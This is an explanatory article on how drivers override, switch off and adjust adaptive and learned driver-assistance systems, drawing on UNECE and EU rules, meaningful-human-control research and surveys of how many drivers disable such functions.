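# User override of adaptive vehicle systems: switching a function off and keeping a say in its decisions

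## Learned driving behaviour and the controls a driver has over it

Many new cars can hold a speed, keep their distance from the vehicle ahead and steer along a lane while the driver watches the road. Engineers wrote the older versions of this behaviour as rules, but much of the newer behaviour comes from models trained on data. This learned behaviour can change with a software update, and in some cars it shifts towards one driver's habits. User override, in the broad sense, covers all the ways a driver can intervene to change that behaviour.

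A driver whose assisted car is doing 120 km/h on a motorway may prefer 105. She can brake, lower the speed with a switch on the steering wheel, or turn the assistance off and drive herself. In the 2025 Hyundai Tucson, a short press of the switch takes off 1 km/h and a held press takes off 10, according to the manual page *Smart Cruise Control operation*. She could also have set a speed cap before the trip, or picked a calmer driving profile, a preset that changes speed, following distance and lane changes together. If the car adapts to its driver, she can drive it her own way for a while and wait for it to learn.

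A driver who switches the assistance off has to do all the driving herself. Braking usually means she has to restart the assistance, but if she nudges the speed instead, it continues at the speed she chose. A speed cap or driving profile takes effect before a problem arises. Waiting for the car to learn may not change its cruising speed at all, because of where that behaviour comes from.

### Where the behaviour comes from

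The simplest source of driving behaviour is a rule with adjustable settings, and the usual example is adaptive cruise control. *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (Xu, Adouane and colleagues, 2026) describes its two modes. On an open road it holds the speed the driver set, and behind a slower vehicle it adjusts the speed to keep a safe gap. Engineers often express that gap as a time. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second, so a two-second gap is 60 metres and a 1.5-second gap is 45. The manufacturer writes the rule and fixes the range of the settings. The driver can change a setting within that range at any time and easily foresee the effect. Genesis' *Smart Cruise Control settings*, for the 2025 GV70, lists three such settings: distance, acceleration and response speed. Xu and colleagues point out that carmakers typically calibrate the function for an average driver, and it often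 doesn't behave as the person driving expects.

A second source is a model that the manufacturer trains for all its cars. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* attempts to drive the car to its destination, handling curves, turns, intersections, roundabouts, and highway entrances and exits. A neural network produces this behaviour, and Tesla changes the network through updates. Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6*, a third-party copy of Tesla's release notes, lists a reduction in "minor tailgating behaviors" and an upgrade to the network's reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses a score to strengthen actions that led to good results.

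A driver whose rule-based cruise control follows too closely can lengthen the gap setting. If a trained model follows too closely, the driver can use any options the manufacturer has added on top of the model, such as Tesla's driving profiles, but only the manufacturer can change the model itself. The driver gets that change when the car installs the new version, along with every other change in that version.

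Regulators have begun to treat such software separately. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the drafting of vehicle rules that the European Union and many other countries apply. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help the driver with steering and speed at the same time. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks such rules, lists an April 2026 proposal to amend the regulation that would, among other things, clarify the testing requirements and the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms. Repeatability here presumably means that the same test produces the same behaviour when repeated, which engineers can largely take for granted with a simple rule.

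The third source is a model that adapts to one driver. Hyundai announced a cruise control of this kind in 2019. A computer uses camera and radar data to work out the distance the driver keeps, how quickly she accelerates and how quickly she responds to traffic, and relates all three to speed and driving conditions. Hyundai claims that the algorithm distinguishes more than 10,000 patterns and avoids learning unsafe ones, but its announcement gives no test results for either claim.

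Versions of this function are now on sale. Kia's *Based on driving style*, for the 2027 Telluride, describes cruise control that follows the driver's own distance, acceleration and reaction speed, and learns only while she drives the vehicle. The driver therefore changes the model gradually over ordinary trips, mostly without intending to. Genesis' *Driver Assistance* describes a menu where the driver can also view and change the learned settings by hand. The manufacturer still decides what the function can learn. When the driver leaves the mode, Kia's system keeps the three learned values at the level they had reached.

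Kia's function does not learn cruising speed. It adapts how the car approaches the speed the driver has set and how it follows other vehicles, so a driver who finds 120 km/h too fast has to lower the set speed herself. Researchers are trying to teach cars more than this. Xu and colleagues used one driver's presses of the accelerator to teach a car how briskly to speed up when overtaking. Their data came from a single person on three round trips in one Renault, so the method is still only a demonstration.

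A single car's driving behaviour can come from several sources. According to Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, all Tesla vehicles have cruise control with an adjustable following distance, and some also have Full Self-Driving. The function that is running determines who can change the behaviour and how soon.

### Route, manoeuvre and moment-to-moment control

Researchers usually sort driving decisions into three levels. The strategic level is the choice of route, such as taking the motorway or the old road. The tactical level is the choice of manoeuvre, such as whether to overtake a lorry or accept a gap at a junction. The operational level is moment-to-moment control of the steering wheel and pedals. UNECE uses the lower two in its regulation, where tactical functions are the real-time planning of manoeuvres and operational functions are the basic control actions that move the vehicle.

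A driver's complaint that the car is "too fast" can apply to any of these levels. The navigation may have routed her onto a motorway when she would have preferred a slower road. The car may have pulled out and sped up to pass a lorry. Or it may enter a bend at a speed that presses her against the door. Lowering the set speed by 10 km/h helps in the bend but does not change the route.

The driver and the system often divide the levels between them. In the overtakes that Xu and colleagues studied, the driver chose the moment and steered into the next lane, while cruise control managed the acceleration. The driver had decision authority (the power to determine what the vehicle does on a given matter) over the lane change, but could control its pace only with the pedals.

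UNECE distinguishes three ways in which a manoeuvre steered by the system, such as a lane change, can begin. The driver may command it, the system may propose it and wait for the driver to confirm, or the system may start it by itself after giving the driver enough notice to react. UNECE left the detailed requirements for the third case blank in the original 2024 text. In BMW's iX3 with the optional motorway assistant, the car suggests a lane change and the driver confirms it with just a glance into the mirror on that side.

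### Partial automation and the driver's responsibility

Partial automation means that a system steers and controls speed together while the driver must supervise. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes this as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Cruise control alone is Level 1 because it leaves the steering to the driver. UNECE's regulation covers Level 2. Under it, the driver alone is responsible for controlling the vehicle, even during manoeuvres that the system started, and the assistance may not limit her ability to intervene at any time. When she starts a manoeuvre herself, UNECE does not expect the system to ensure that the manoeuvre complies with traffic rules.

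In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman explains that a Level 2 system doesn't have to warn the driver of a problem. The driver is supposed to notice it and intervene, and people often presume that she is to blame for a crash even if the automation was steering. The level is also a poor guide to what a car can do. A system that turns at junctions and stops at red lights (informally "Level 2+") stays at Level 2 as long as its manufacturer declares that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. Koopman argues that because the level depends on this declaration, two cars of nearly equal ability can leave the person inside in very different legal positions.

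To support the driver's duty to supervise, UNECE requires the car to monitor her attention. Above 10 km/h, the car must warn her if she has looked away from the road for five seconds. If she still does not respond, the warnings grow stronger, and eventually the system stops the car. (UNECE calls this inattention "driver disengagement", which is unrelated to disengaging a function.) The regulation sets requirements for vehicles, not drivers, so national law still decides who pays or faces charges after a crash. But the starting point is that the driver in the opening case is responsible for the 120 km/h, whatever rule or model produced it.

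### Disable, disengage and override

Disabling a function means switching it off in advance, for one trip or permanently. Disengaging it means ending it while it is running, so that the driver must restart it. Overriding it means briefly replacing its action with the driver's own, whether or not the system then resumes. Manuals and researchers use these words loosely, and the difference is easiest to see in adaptive cruise control.

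Suppose a driver has set cruise control to 110 km/h and presses the accelerator to pass a lorry, taking the car to 120. Kia's *Accelerating temporarily* explains that the set speed does not change. Jaguar says that when she releases the pedal, cruise control operates again and the car slows to the set speed, or to a lower one if there is traffic ahead. She has overridden the system for a few seconds without switching it off, so she does not have to restart it.

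Suppose a driver with cruise control set to 110 brakes to 90. On most cars, this both overrides the system's speed and disengages the function. In Honda's *Canceling ACC* (2018), the brake pedal cancels cruise control just as a cancel button does, and the driver can return to the earlier speed with the resume switch. A driver who braked because 110 was too fast will therefore get 110 again after pressing "resume". In *Smart Cruise Control Operation*, Hyundai asks drivers to check the road before resuming, since the car may speed up or slow down sharply.

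A driver disables cruise control with its main switch or, on some cars, through a settings menu. Honda has a button marked MAIN for this. Pressing the switch while cruise control is running both disengages and disables it. According to the Ford manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Canceling the Set Speed*, switching the system off also erases the set speed, but braking does not. According to Kia's *Turning off Smart Cruise Control*, in cars that also have a manual speed limiter, the long press that turns cruise control off turns the limiter on.

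Under UNECE's rules for Level 2 systems, a system in "off" mode cannot assist at all. In "on" mode it is either active or on stand-by, ready but producing no steering or speed commands. The driver must be able to switch it off at any time, and it must be off at each new start of the vehicle, whatever she selected on the last trip. During an override, the system may stay active as long as the driver's input has priority. In the 2024 text, speed control resumes by itself after the driver has used the accelerator. If she has braked harder than the system was braking, it may resume only after she takes a separate action. Her steering overrides the system's, and the effort needed may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight.

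UNECE defines "driver override" as any temporary intervention through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering, so the term covers braking whether or not the assistance resumes afterwards. Whether it resumes matters a great deal to the driver. With ordinary cruise control, a driver can speed up briefly by pressing the accelerator and return to the set speed by releasing it, but to slow down briefly she has to brake and then restart the function, or lower the set speed and later raise it again.

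There are exceptions for both pedals. For the Telluride, Kia's *Temporarily canceling Smart Cruise Control* lists pressing the accelerator continuously "for a certain period of time" as one of the events that cancel the function, so a long enough override disengages it. In BMW's iX3, the driver can brake gently without deactivating the assistance, and the car then accelerates back to its previous speed. The same pedal movement therefore has different effects in these cars.

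The remaining controls mostly change what a function will do later. A driver can have all of them and still lack a real say in the function's decisions, for instance if an error becomes apparent too late for her to act on it.

| Control | What the driver decides with it | When it acts | How long its effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | Whether the function can run at all | Before it would run | For the trip, or until she switches it on again |
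| Disengage | That a running function ends | At once | Until she restarts it |
| Override | What the car does at this moment | While she presses a pedal or steers | Usually until she lets go |
| Correction | One detail, such as the set speed, while the function stays on | Within seconds | Until she changes it again or the function switches off |
| Constraint | A limit that the system may not pass, such as a top speed | Whenever the system would pass the limit | Until she changes or removes the limit |
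| Driving profile | The general manner of driving | From the moment she picks it | Until she picks another |
| Teaching | How the car should behave in similar situations | On later trips, once the system has learned | Until new learning or a reset replaces it |
| Reset | That the system deletes what it learned about her | From the deletion on | Until the system learns again |
| Rollback | A return to an earlier version of the software, if the manufacturer allows one | After installation | Until the next update |

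## What makes control over a system meaningful

A driver can have a brake pedal, an off switch and a menu full of settings and still have little influence over what her car does. The same problem arose earlier in the debate over autonomous weapons, where a common safeguard was to put a human operator in the chain of decisions. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, such an operator often has too little information and time to judge the situation, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. Critics therefore asked for "meaningful human control". A system is under such control if it responds to the relevant people's reasons and someone can trace its actions to a responsible person.

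### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave this demand a philosophical basis and meant it to cover cars as well as weapons. They start from a theory of ordinary responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process behind her decision responds to reasons and is truly her own. An agoraphobic man who cannot bring himself to leave the house to help someone in danger fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both tests to people who act through machines, calling the first tracking and the second tracing.

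The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to change when the human reasons relevant to the situation change. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury responds to the room's temperature but not its humidity. Good results alone do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that always told wolves from huskies, but did so by the snow in the background of the wolf photos. Similarly, a car that slows outside a school only because its map lists a lower speed limit there may seem to respond to the children, but it will still drive too fast past children on a street without that limit.

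The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to anything at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. If someone else had tampered with his brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. With an automated car, it may trace back to an engineer.

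Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the tracing condition is met only if the person held responsible has suitable training and a technically feasible way to act on that responsibility. In 2018, an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg with a human test driver on board. On this account, arbitrarily declaring that driver, or a software engineer, responsible would not satisfy the condition. The same requirements apply to a Level 2 system, where the manufacturer's declaration makes the driver responsible.

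Neither condition requires the person in control to be the driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead. If a car is built not to exceed the legal speed limit, it might track lawmakers' reasons closely, and its engineers might understand it thoroughly, while the driver has no say over her top speed. Meaningful human control is therefore a broader standard than user override, and the two can conflict. Kozlovski gives the example of a passenger who wants to be home in time for a football game and doesn't mind ignoring a stop sign that other drivers often overlook. The car should take account of his preferences, but it also has to obey the sign.

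Kozlovski's main objection is that the theory has paid little attention to cases where reasons do not favour one action. Overtaking a lorry might save two minutes, while staying behind it might make for a calmer drive. If neither consideration outweighs the other, a car could register both perfectly and still have no basis for choosing. This seems a good argument for giving the driver decision authority, at least where every option is safe and legal, because her choice can settle what the reasons leave open.

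A system can also track some reasons and miss others. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, distinguish proximal reasons, which are specific and personal, from distal ones, which are general and often implicit. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with AI agents in general, warns that a system can follow proximal reasons perfectly and still fail on distal ones. For example, a car might carry out every lane change its driver commands while taking her along a motorway she had wanted to avoid.

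### Four properties that designers can check

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft group of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, derived four properties from them that are more concrete. Their running example is a car that can normally complete a trip by itself while the driver supervises. The car does not monitor whether she is paying attention, although UNECE's rules for Level 2 systems now require such monitoring.

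The first property is an explicit domain of use that covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. Carmakers already define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, for which they designed a function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add moral considerations, such as safety, travel time and the independence of older people. A motorway assistant might be able to steer along a street where children play, but its makers might still decide that it shouldn't. Software can enforce part of this boundary through geofencing, which restricts a function to mapped areas, but the moral part will stay unclear because people disagree about it.

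Second, the driver's understanding of the situation must be compatible with the system's model of it. If the driver believes the car is in control while the car operates as if she is, nobody is steering. UNECE's stand-by mode, in which a function is on but inactive, allows this confusion.

The third property concerns ability and authority, and matters most for user override. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from the human-factors researcher Flemisch and his colleagues:

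ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility

A person should have authority only over what she is able to control, and should bear responsibility only for what she has authority over. If a car waits until the last second to warn of a danger, the driver still has the authority to act but no longer has the ability. UNECE's rules make the Level 2 driver solely responsible for controlling the vehicle, so by this principle she would need full authority and full ability at every moment. The rules give her the authority, but her ability depends on her attention, her skill and the time she has.

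The fourth property is a link between the system's actions and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. The link has to work in both directions. The car should help people see what their role requires of them. For example, if it recognises a crash ahead and pulls over, it should remind the driver of her duty to help the victims. An investigator should also be able to trace a car's action back to the human decisions behind it. Tracing is probably the harder of the two when the behaviour is learned. If a car follows more closely after an update, there may be no single decision in training that explains the change.

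Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, but do not claim that they are sufficient together. Each property comes in degrees, and the paper sets no minimum for any of them.

### What Tesla drivers reported

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues at Delft (2025) applied the two conditions to cars on the road. They reanalysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, the test version of what is now Full Self-Driving (Supervised), leaving out the four held in German.

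To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for mentions of four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. For each mention, they checked whether the feature had done what Tesla says it does and whether the driver had found it safe and trustworthy. Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping met both tests in more than 80% of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings met them much less consistently. Drivers described cars braking for no reason or failing to react to debris on the road.

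Some features worked as Tesla intended and still bothered the driver. One man's car warned him and braked hard for a vehicle turning across his path about 200 metres ahead, although the vehicle would easily have cleared the road in time. He worried that someone would hit him from behind. Another driver's car stayed in its lane but passed parked vehicles too closely for comfort. Every feature that fell short of the manufacturer's description disappointed the driver, but so did some that met it. A car can therefore track its maker's reasons better than its driver's, even on safety, where one would expect the two to agree.

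The results on tracing were also mixed. Drivers generally knew what Tesla asked of them, and 19 explicitly accepted that control and responsibility were theirs, but their behaviour varied. Thirty-nine mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one, and some applied just enough force to stop the car's reminders. Many were alert and ready to intervene in Full Self-Driving Beta, which they found unpredictable, but relaxed and less prepared to intervene in Autopilot, which they trusted. Suryana and colleagues conclude that Tesla's systems do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control.

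That verdict needs some caution because the team recruited its participants from online Tesla groups and did not ask them about meaningful human control as such. The counts cover only what participants mentioned, so although 19 accepted responsibility, the other 80 did not necessarily reject it. The study also assessed tracing largely by whether drivers followed Tesla's instructions. This measures only part of the condition, because a driver can keep both hands on the wheel without any idea what the car will do next.

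Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, asks how engineers could build tracking into a car. His interviews with experts suggest that several reasons usually apply at once and that their importance depends on the situation. His test case is a car overtaking a cyclist. His method scores each path the car might take by how well it serves each person's reasons, combines the scores, considers the balance between the people involved, and selects a path. This evaluation runs alongside the existing planning software, so engineers do not need to design a new controller.

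In the dissertation's driving-simulator experiment, data on how people drove revealed aspects of tracking in particular events but could not establish tracing, because tracing depends on what a person understands and accepts, which driving data do not record. In one of the deliberately debatable propositions that accompany the dissertation, Suryana claims that a human operator will keep feeling responsible only if she continuously sees the situation as potentially hazardous. The Tesla interviews suggest the same. If he is right, every improvement that makes a Level 2 system feel safer also weakens the supervision it relies on.

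### Authority, ability and the feeling of control

A driver's "control" can refer to three different things. The first is the authority to make decisions, such as choosing the speed or lane, which depends on how the manufacturer built the car. The second is the ability to use that authority in time, which also depends on the driver and the situation. The third is the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, which can differ from the driver's actual influence.

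If a button marked "gentle braking" has no effect on the car, it gives the driver no authority over the braking and no way to intervene in time. She could still have a strong sense of agency, because how hard a car brakes varies with the traffic, and after pressing the button she may notice a few soft stops and credit them to her choice.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested such placebo controls in an experimental social-media feed, with settings that supposedly changed which posts appeared. The settings worked for some users and acted at random for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the results did not match what they expected, they often blamed themselves. It is hard to tell whether a setting works in a feed, or in a car's driving style, because users don't see what would have happened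 under a different setting.

People can feel more in control when a computer ignores some of their commands. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked participants to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In one condition the computer carried out every command. In the other it silently ignored the wrong ones, which made the square easier to reach. Participants felt more in control in the second condition, although the computer had discarded a large share of their commands. They seem to have judged their control partly by how well the task went.

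Automation does not always have this effect. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian and colleagues, 2012), participants avoided other aircraft in a flight simulator at four levels of automation. As the automation took over more of the task, they reported less control and judged the time between their action and its result to be longer, which psychologists read as a sign of weaker agency. The help in the dot experiment was invisible and left people steering, while the aircraft automation visibly took over their decisions. That may explain the different results, but no experiment here compares the two kinds of automation.

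Other research concerns controls that work but have little effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people for accurate forecasts of how students would rank on a standardised maths test. Participants could use their own judgement or an algorithm, and knew that the algorithm's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. About a third chose the algorithm when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points.

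In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much participants could adjust the algorithm's forecasts. Just under half chose the algorithm when they could not adjust them, compared with roughly 70% when they could. People wanted some influence, but the amount made little difference, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 points. Those who could adjust the forecasts also forecast better overall, because they were more likely to choose the algorithm, which outperformed their own judgement.

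Carmakers can learn from this result that a small adjustment may be enough to make drivers accept an automated function. The result also gives drivers a reason for suspicion, since their willingness to use a function is weak evidence of how much of it they control. The forecasters faced no traffic or physical danger, so the percentages should not be applied to cars.

The Tesla interviews offer the closest comparison from real driving, although they did not directly measure the sense of agency. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues sorted the same interviews by driving task instead of by safety feature in an earlier analysis, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They found 26 passages in which drivers felt safe about the car's braking, and in seven of those the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Two drivers said they felt safe because they could step in quickly.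 One of them kept his foot near the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override a sudden stop. His pedal worked, unlike a placebo, but his confidence came from his own readiness to use it. A less attentive driver with the same pedal would have no good reason to feel as confident.

A speed cap that works perfectly but sits four levels deep in the touchscreen menu gives the driver authority over her top speed, but she can't always use it. Searching for a minute before she leaves home is little trouble. On the approach to a bend, she has no realistic way of setting the cap, and looking for it takes her eyes off the road. She may also never learn that it exists, and then it adds nothing to her sense of agency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult.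 Burying a setting makes the check unduly difficult, even if the setting works.

The last case is a driver who is allowed to intervene but has no time to do so. UNECE guarantees that her steering takes priority over the system's, so her authority is complete. But suppose the car drifts towards a barrier without warning and she notices half a second before impact. Calvert and colleagues describe such situations as operational control without meaningful control. Accident analyses show that a driver in an emergency can have a working steering wheel and pedals and still be unable to use them.

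In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers of a highly automated car took between 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when there was no urgency. At 108 km/h, a car travels between 60 and 780 metres in that time. The results show how much drivers differ, but not how fast an attentive Level 2 driver can brake. A design that works for a driver who needs two seconds can leave a slower driver with authority she cannot use in time, and with the blame if the car crashes.

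### Overriding and stopping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes a similar distinction between changing what a system does and switching it off. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A separate point requires that the overseer can intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

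In a car, disregarding an output could mean ignoring a suggested lane change, and overriding it could mean steering back while the car is changing lanes. The driver can reverse a completed lane change by returning to her old lane, but she cannot reverse a sudden stop that has already caused a collision. Switching off the assistance at 120 km/h ends the software's control, but it meets the stop requirement only if somebody is ready to drive, because otherwise the car is not in a safe state.

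Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to the driving systems of ordinary cars. Before a manufacturer can sell a car model in the EU, a national authority must certify that it meets common technical rules, a procedure called type approval. The AI Act lists the type-approval laws in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2 exempts high-risk systems in products under those laws from most of the Act, including Article 14. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain further vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 14 can therefore influence future rules, but drivers cannot rely on it to demand a particular control in their cars today. Their protection comes from vehicle regulations such as UNECE's.

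Article 14 is also written for a different overseer. It requires providers to supply the system to a "deployer" in a way that makes oversight possible, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A company with a fleet of cars could be a deployer, but a private driver on her way to work is not.

### Questions to ask of any control

The philosophy, the experiments and the hard cases suggest six questions for judging a control, whatever its manufacturer calls it.

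- Does it change the outcome? The car must behave differently because the driver used the control, in situations where it would otherwise have done something else. The button that does nothing fails here, however satisfied its users are.
- Does it work in time? This includes the time the driver needs to notice the problem, decide and find the control, as well as the time the car takes to respond.
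- Does it act on the matter the driver cares about? A smoother lane change does not help someone who wanted to stay in her lane.
- What does it cost? She may lose other assistance that she wanted to keep, or have to take her eyes off the road, or arrive later.
- How long does the effect last? It may end when she lifts her foot, when she parks, or at the next update. A manufacturer can also withdraw the control itself, as has happened with a speed cap.
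- Can she see the effect? Without feedback, she cannot tell a working control from a placebo or notice that it has stopped working.

A driver who has set a Hyundai Tucson to 120 km/h but would prefer 105 can lower the set speed with one held press and five short ones. The change takes a few seconds, she can check it on the speedometer, and the assistance stays on. On most cars, braking acts sooner but switches off the assistance, and pressing "resume" returns the car to 120 km/h.

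If the car enters a bend at 105 and the driver finds that too fast, the brake is a better choice than the switch. Pressing the switch may take too long, and it also lowers her speed on the straight road afterwards. The brake slows the car immediately and where she needs it to, and having to restart the assistance is a minor inconvenience.

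## Switching a function off

A driver who doesn't want her car's lane keeping can switch it off and steer for herself. How long it stays off depends on the function. It may come back on when she next starts the car, stay off until somebody changes the setting, or be off permanently, for instance because a workshop has removed it.

A single system can combine permanent and temporary switch-offs. In the speed assistance fitted to new European cars, the manufacturer may let the driver permanently silence the chime that announces a new speed limit, but the warning that she is driving too fast comes back at every start. By contrast, UNECE requires Level 2 assistance, a convenience feature, to be off at each new start until the driver turns it on.

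### Speed assistance and lane keeping in EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), usually called the General Safety Regulation, requires carmakers to fit intelligent speed assistance to new motor vehicles, and emergency braking and emergency lane keeping to new cars and vans. The requirements took effect for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024. Britain had no such rule in 2024, according to the RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, but the RAC expected carmakers to leave speed assistance in the cars they sell there because removing it would add cost.

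Speed assistance works out the speed limit from road signs, map data or both, and shows it to the driver. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) lets the manufacturer choose, within detailed rules, how the car responds when the driver exceeds the limit. The car may flash a warning and sound an alert, flash a warning and make the accelerator vibrate or push back, stiffen the accelerator without a warning light, or reduce its own speed. The alert must start sooner the further the driver is over the limit. At a steady 66 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, it starts after three seconds, and at 56 km/h after about five. It may last no more than five seconds, to limit annoyance.

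A car that reduces its own speed must begin slowing within 1.5 seconds and settle at the speed limit or at most 5 km/h below it. The driver can override this by pressing the accelerator harder. The manufacturer may not require drivers to floor the pedal, but a driver may choose that stricter setting. After an override, the speed control stays suspended until, for example, the car is back at the limit, the limit drops, or the driver has kept their foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds.

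A driver can switch speed assistance off completely, or keep the display of the limit and switch off only the warning or the speed control. A light must stay on while the whole system is off. Switching it back on must not take more steps than switching it off. Everything comes back on at the next start, though the manufacturer may make this depend on someone having opened the driver's door. A driver who restarts a stalled engine at a junction would then not have to switch the system off again. The rules do not provide for switching it off permanently. The manufacturer must either protect the system against simple tampering or provide a second way of checking that it works.

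Emergency lane keeping acts only when a driver drifts out of her lane, unlike a Level 2 system, which steers continuously. It warns her and briefly steers, or brakes individual wheels, to bring the car back. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), it must be able to make this correction between 70 and 130 km/h on roads with solid lines. At dashed lines, which drivers may cross, it only has to warn. The Commission explains that cars cannot easily detect whether a driver means to cross a dashed line, and that needless corrections may prompt her to switch the system off.

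Switching off emergency lane keeping takes at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing a button and holding it. The General Safety Regulation also allows a driver to switch off lane keeping and emergency braking only one at a time. Both systems turn back on each time the vehicle starts, and the driver can override them while they are on. The driver must also be able to silence their warning sounds easily without turning off the automatic steering or braking.

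The automatic return protects drivers who forget that they switched a function off. Without it, a driver who switches lane keeping off in March because of roadworks may forget to switch it back on, and she, her family and the car's next owner might drive unprotected for years. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025), in *Driver assist technology saves lives*, note that carmakers also want to keep their high safety ratings. In the United States, a draft of the *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) from IIHS, an insurer-funded safety institute, includes a similar check. Testers will switch speed assistance off, restart the car and see whether the function has come back on.

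### How many drivers switch assistance off, and why

Published estimates of the share of drivers who switch off driver assistance range from one in five to three in five. The highest comes from Australia, where the insurer IAG and Queensland University of Technology surveyed 2,024 drivers of cars with driver assistance. Insurance Business' *New IAG study* reports that 60% of them turn it off. Insurance News quotes the report as finding that "almost half" do so regularly, so the 60% probably includes people who do so only occasionally. The 60% figure predates the August 2026 report, as Telematics Wire's *New study to uncover why drivers are opting out of ADAS tech* (2025) had published it the previous November.

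Another Australian insurer, AAMI, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers for its 2025 Crash Index and found that only one in five had turned off at least one function (Libatique, *One in five Aussies switch off car safety tech*). In random samples of this size, chance would move either figure by two or three percentage points at most, so the rest of the gap must come from differences in the questions and the drivers surveyed.

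British surveys differ in the same way. *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, from the consumer group Which?, reports a January 2025 survey that covered five functions and counted anyone who turned off at least one of them at least some of the time. *vehicle safety systems and the future of driving*, from the road-safety charity Brake, used a broader category that included reversing cameras and parking sensors. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* describes a summer 2026 survey for the car dealer Dick Lovett, and its headline refers to emergency braking alone. The engineering firm MdynamiX conducted the largest of these surveys, *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2025), for the motoring federation FIA, and 84% of the responses came from Germany and Austria.

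| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAG, in Insurance Business | 2,024 Australian drivers of cars with assistance | Turning assistance off | 60% |
| AAMI, in Libatique | Over 2,000 Australian drivers | Having turned off at least one function | 20% |
| Which? | 1,561 UK car owners | Turning off any of five functions, at least some of the time | 54% |
| Brake | 2,033 drivers | Having turned off any safety feature, including reversing cameras | 41% |
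| Dick Lovett, in Carscoops | 1,350 UK motorists | Disabling emergency braking | 21% |
| MdynamiX | 13,374 responses from Europe | Actively switching off lane keeping | 31% |

The surveys disagree much less when compared on a single function, and those that define switching off more broadly report higher figures. For emergency braking, Which? found that 34% of drivers switch it off at least some of the time, while the Dick Lovett survey found that 21% disable it outright. For lane keeping, the figures are 42% in the Which? survey, 31% in MdynamiX's and nearly 45% in the research that Haghani and colleagues cite, which counts anyone who has ever turned it off. The Dick Lovett survey also found that 26% of owners with adaptive cruise control never use it, but these owners have not switched anything off, because the function does nothing until the driver starts it.

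All of these figures are self-reports. Drivers may forget a button they press every morning, or remember something they did for one week as a habit. Observational data are better, and some exist for lane keeping. In a study published in 2018, IIHS researchers checked cars that American owners had brought to dealers for service. They found lane systems switched on in about half of the cars and front-crash prevention switched on in more than nine out of ten. These cars predate the European rules that require systems to return to their default setting, so the results do not show how often drivers switch such systems off today.

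Europe should have much better data. Under the Commission's speed-assistance rules, manufacturers must report how long or how far drivers travel with the system on and off, and while observing or overriding the limit. From July 2024, national authorities had to send the combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years. The rules do not require the Commission to publish them, and the required figures do not separate town streets from motorways or careful drivers from habitual speeders.

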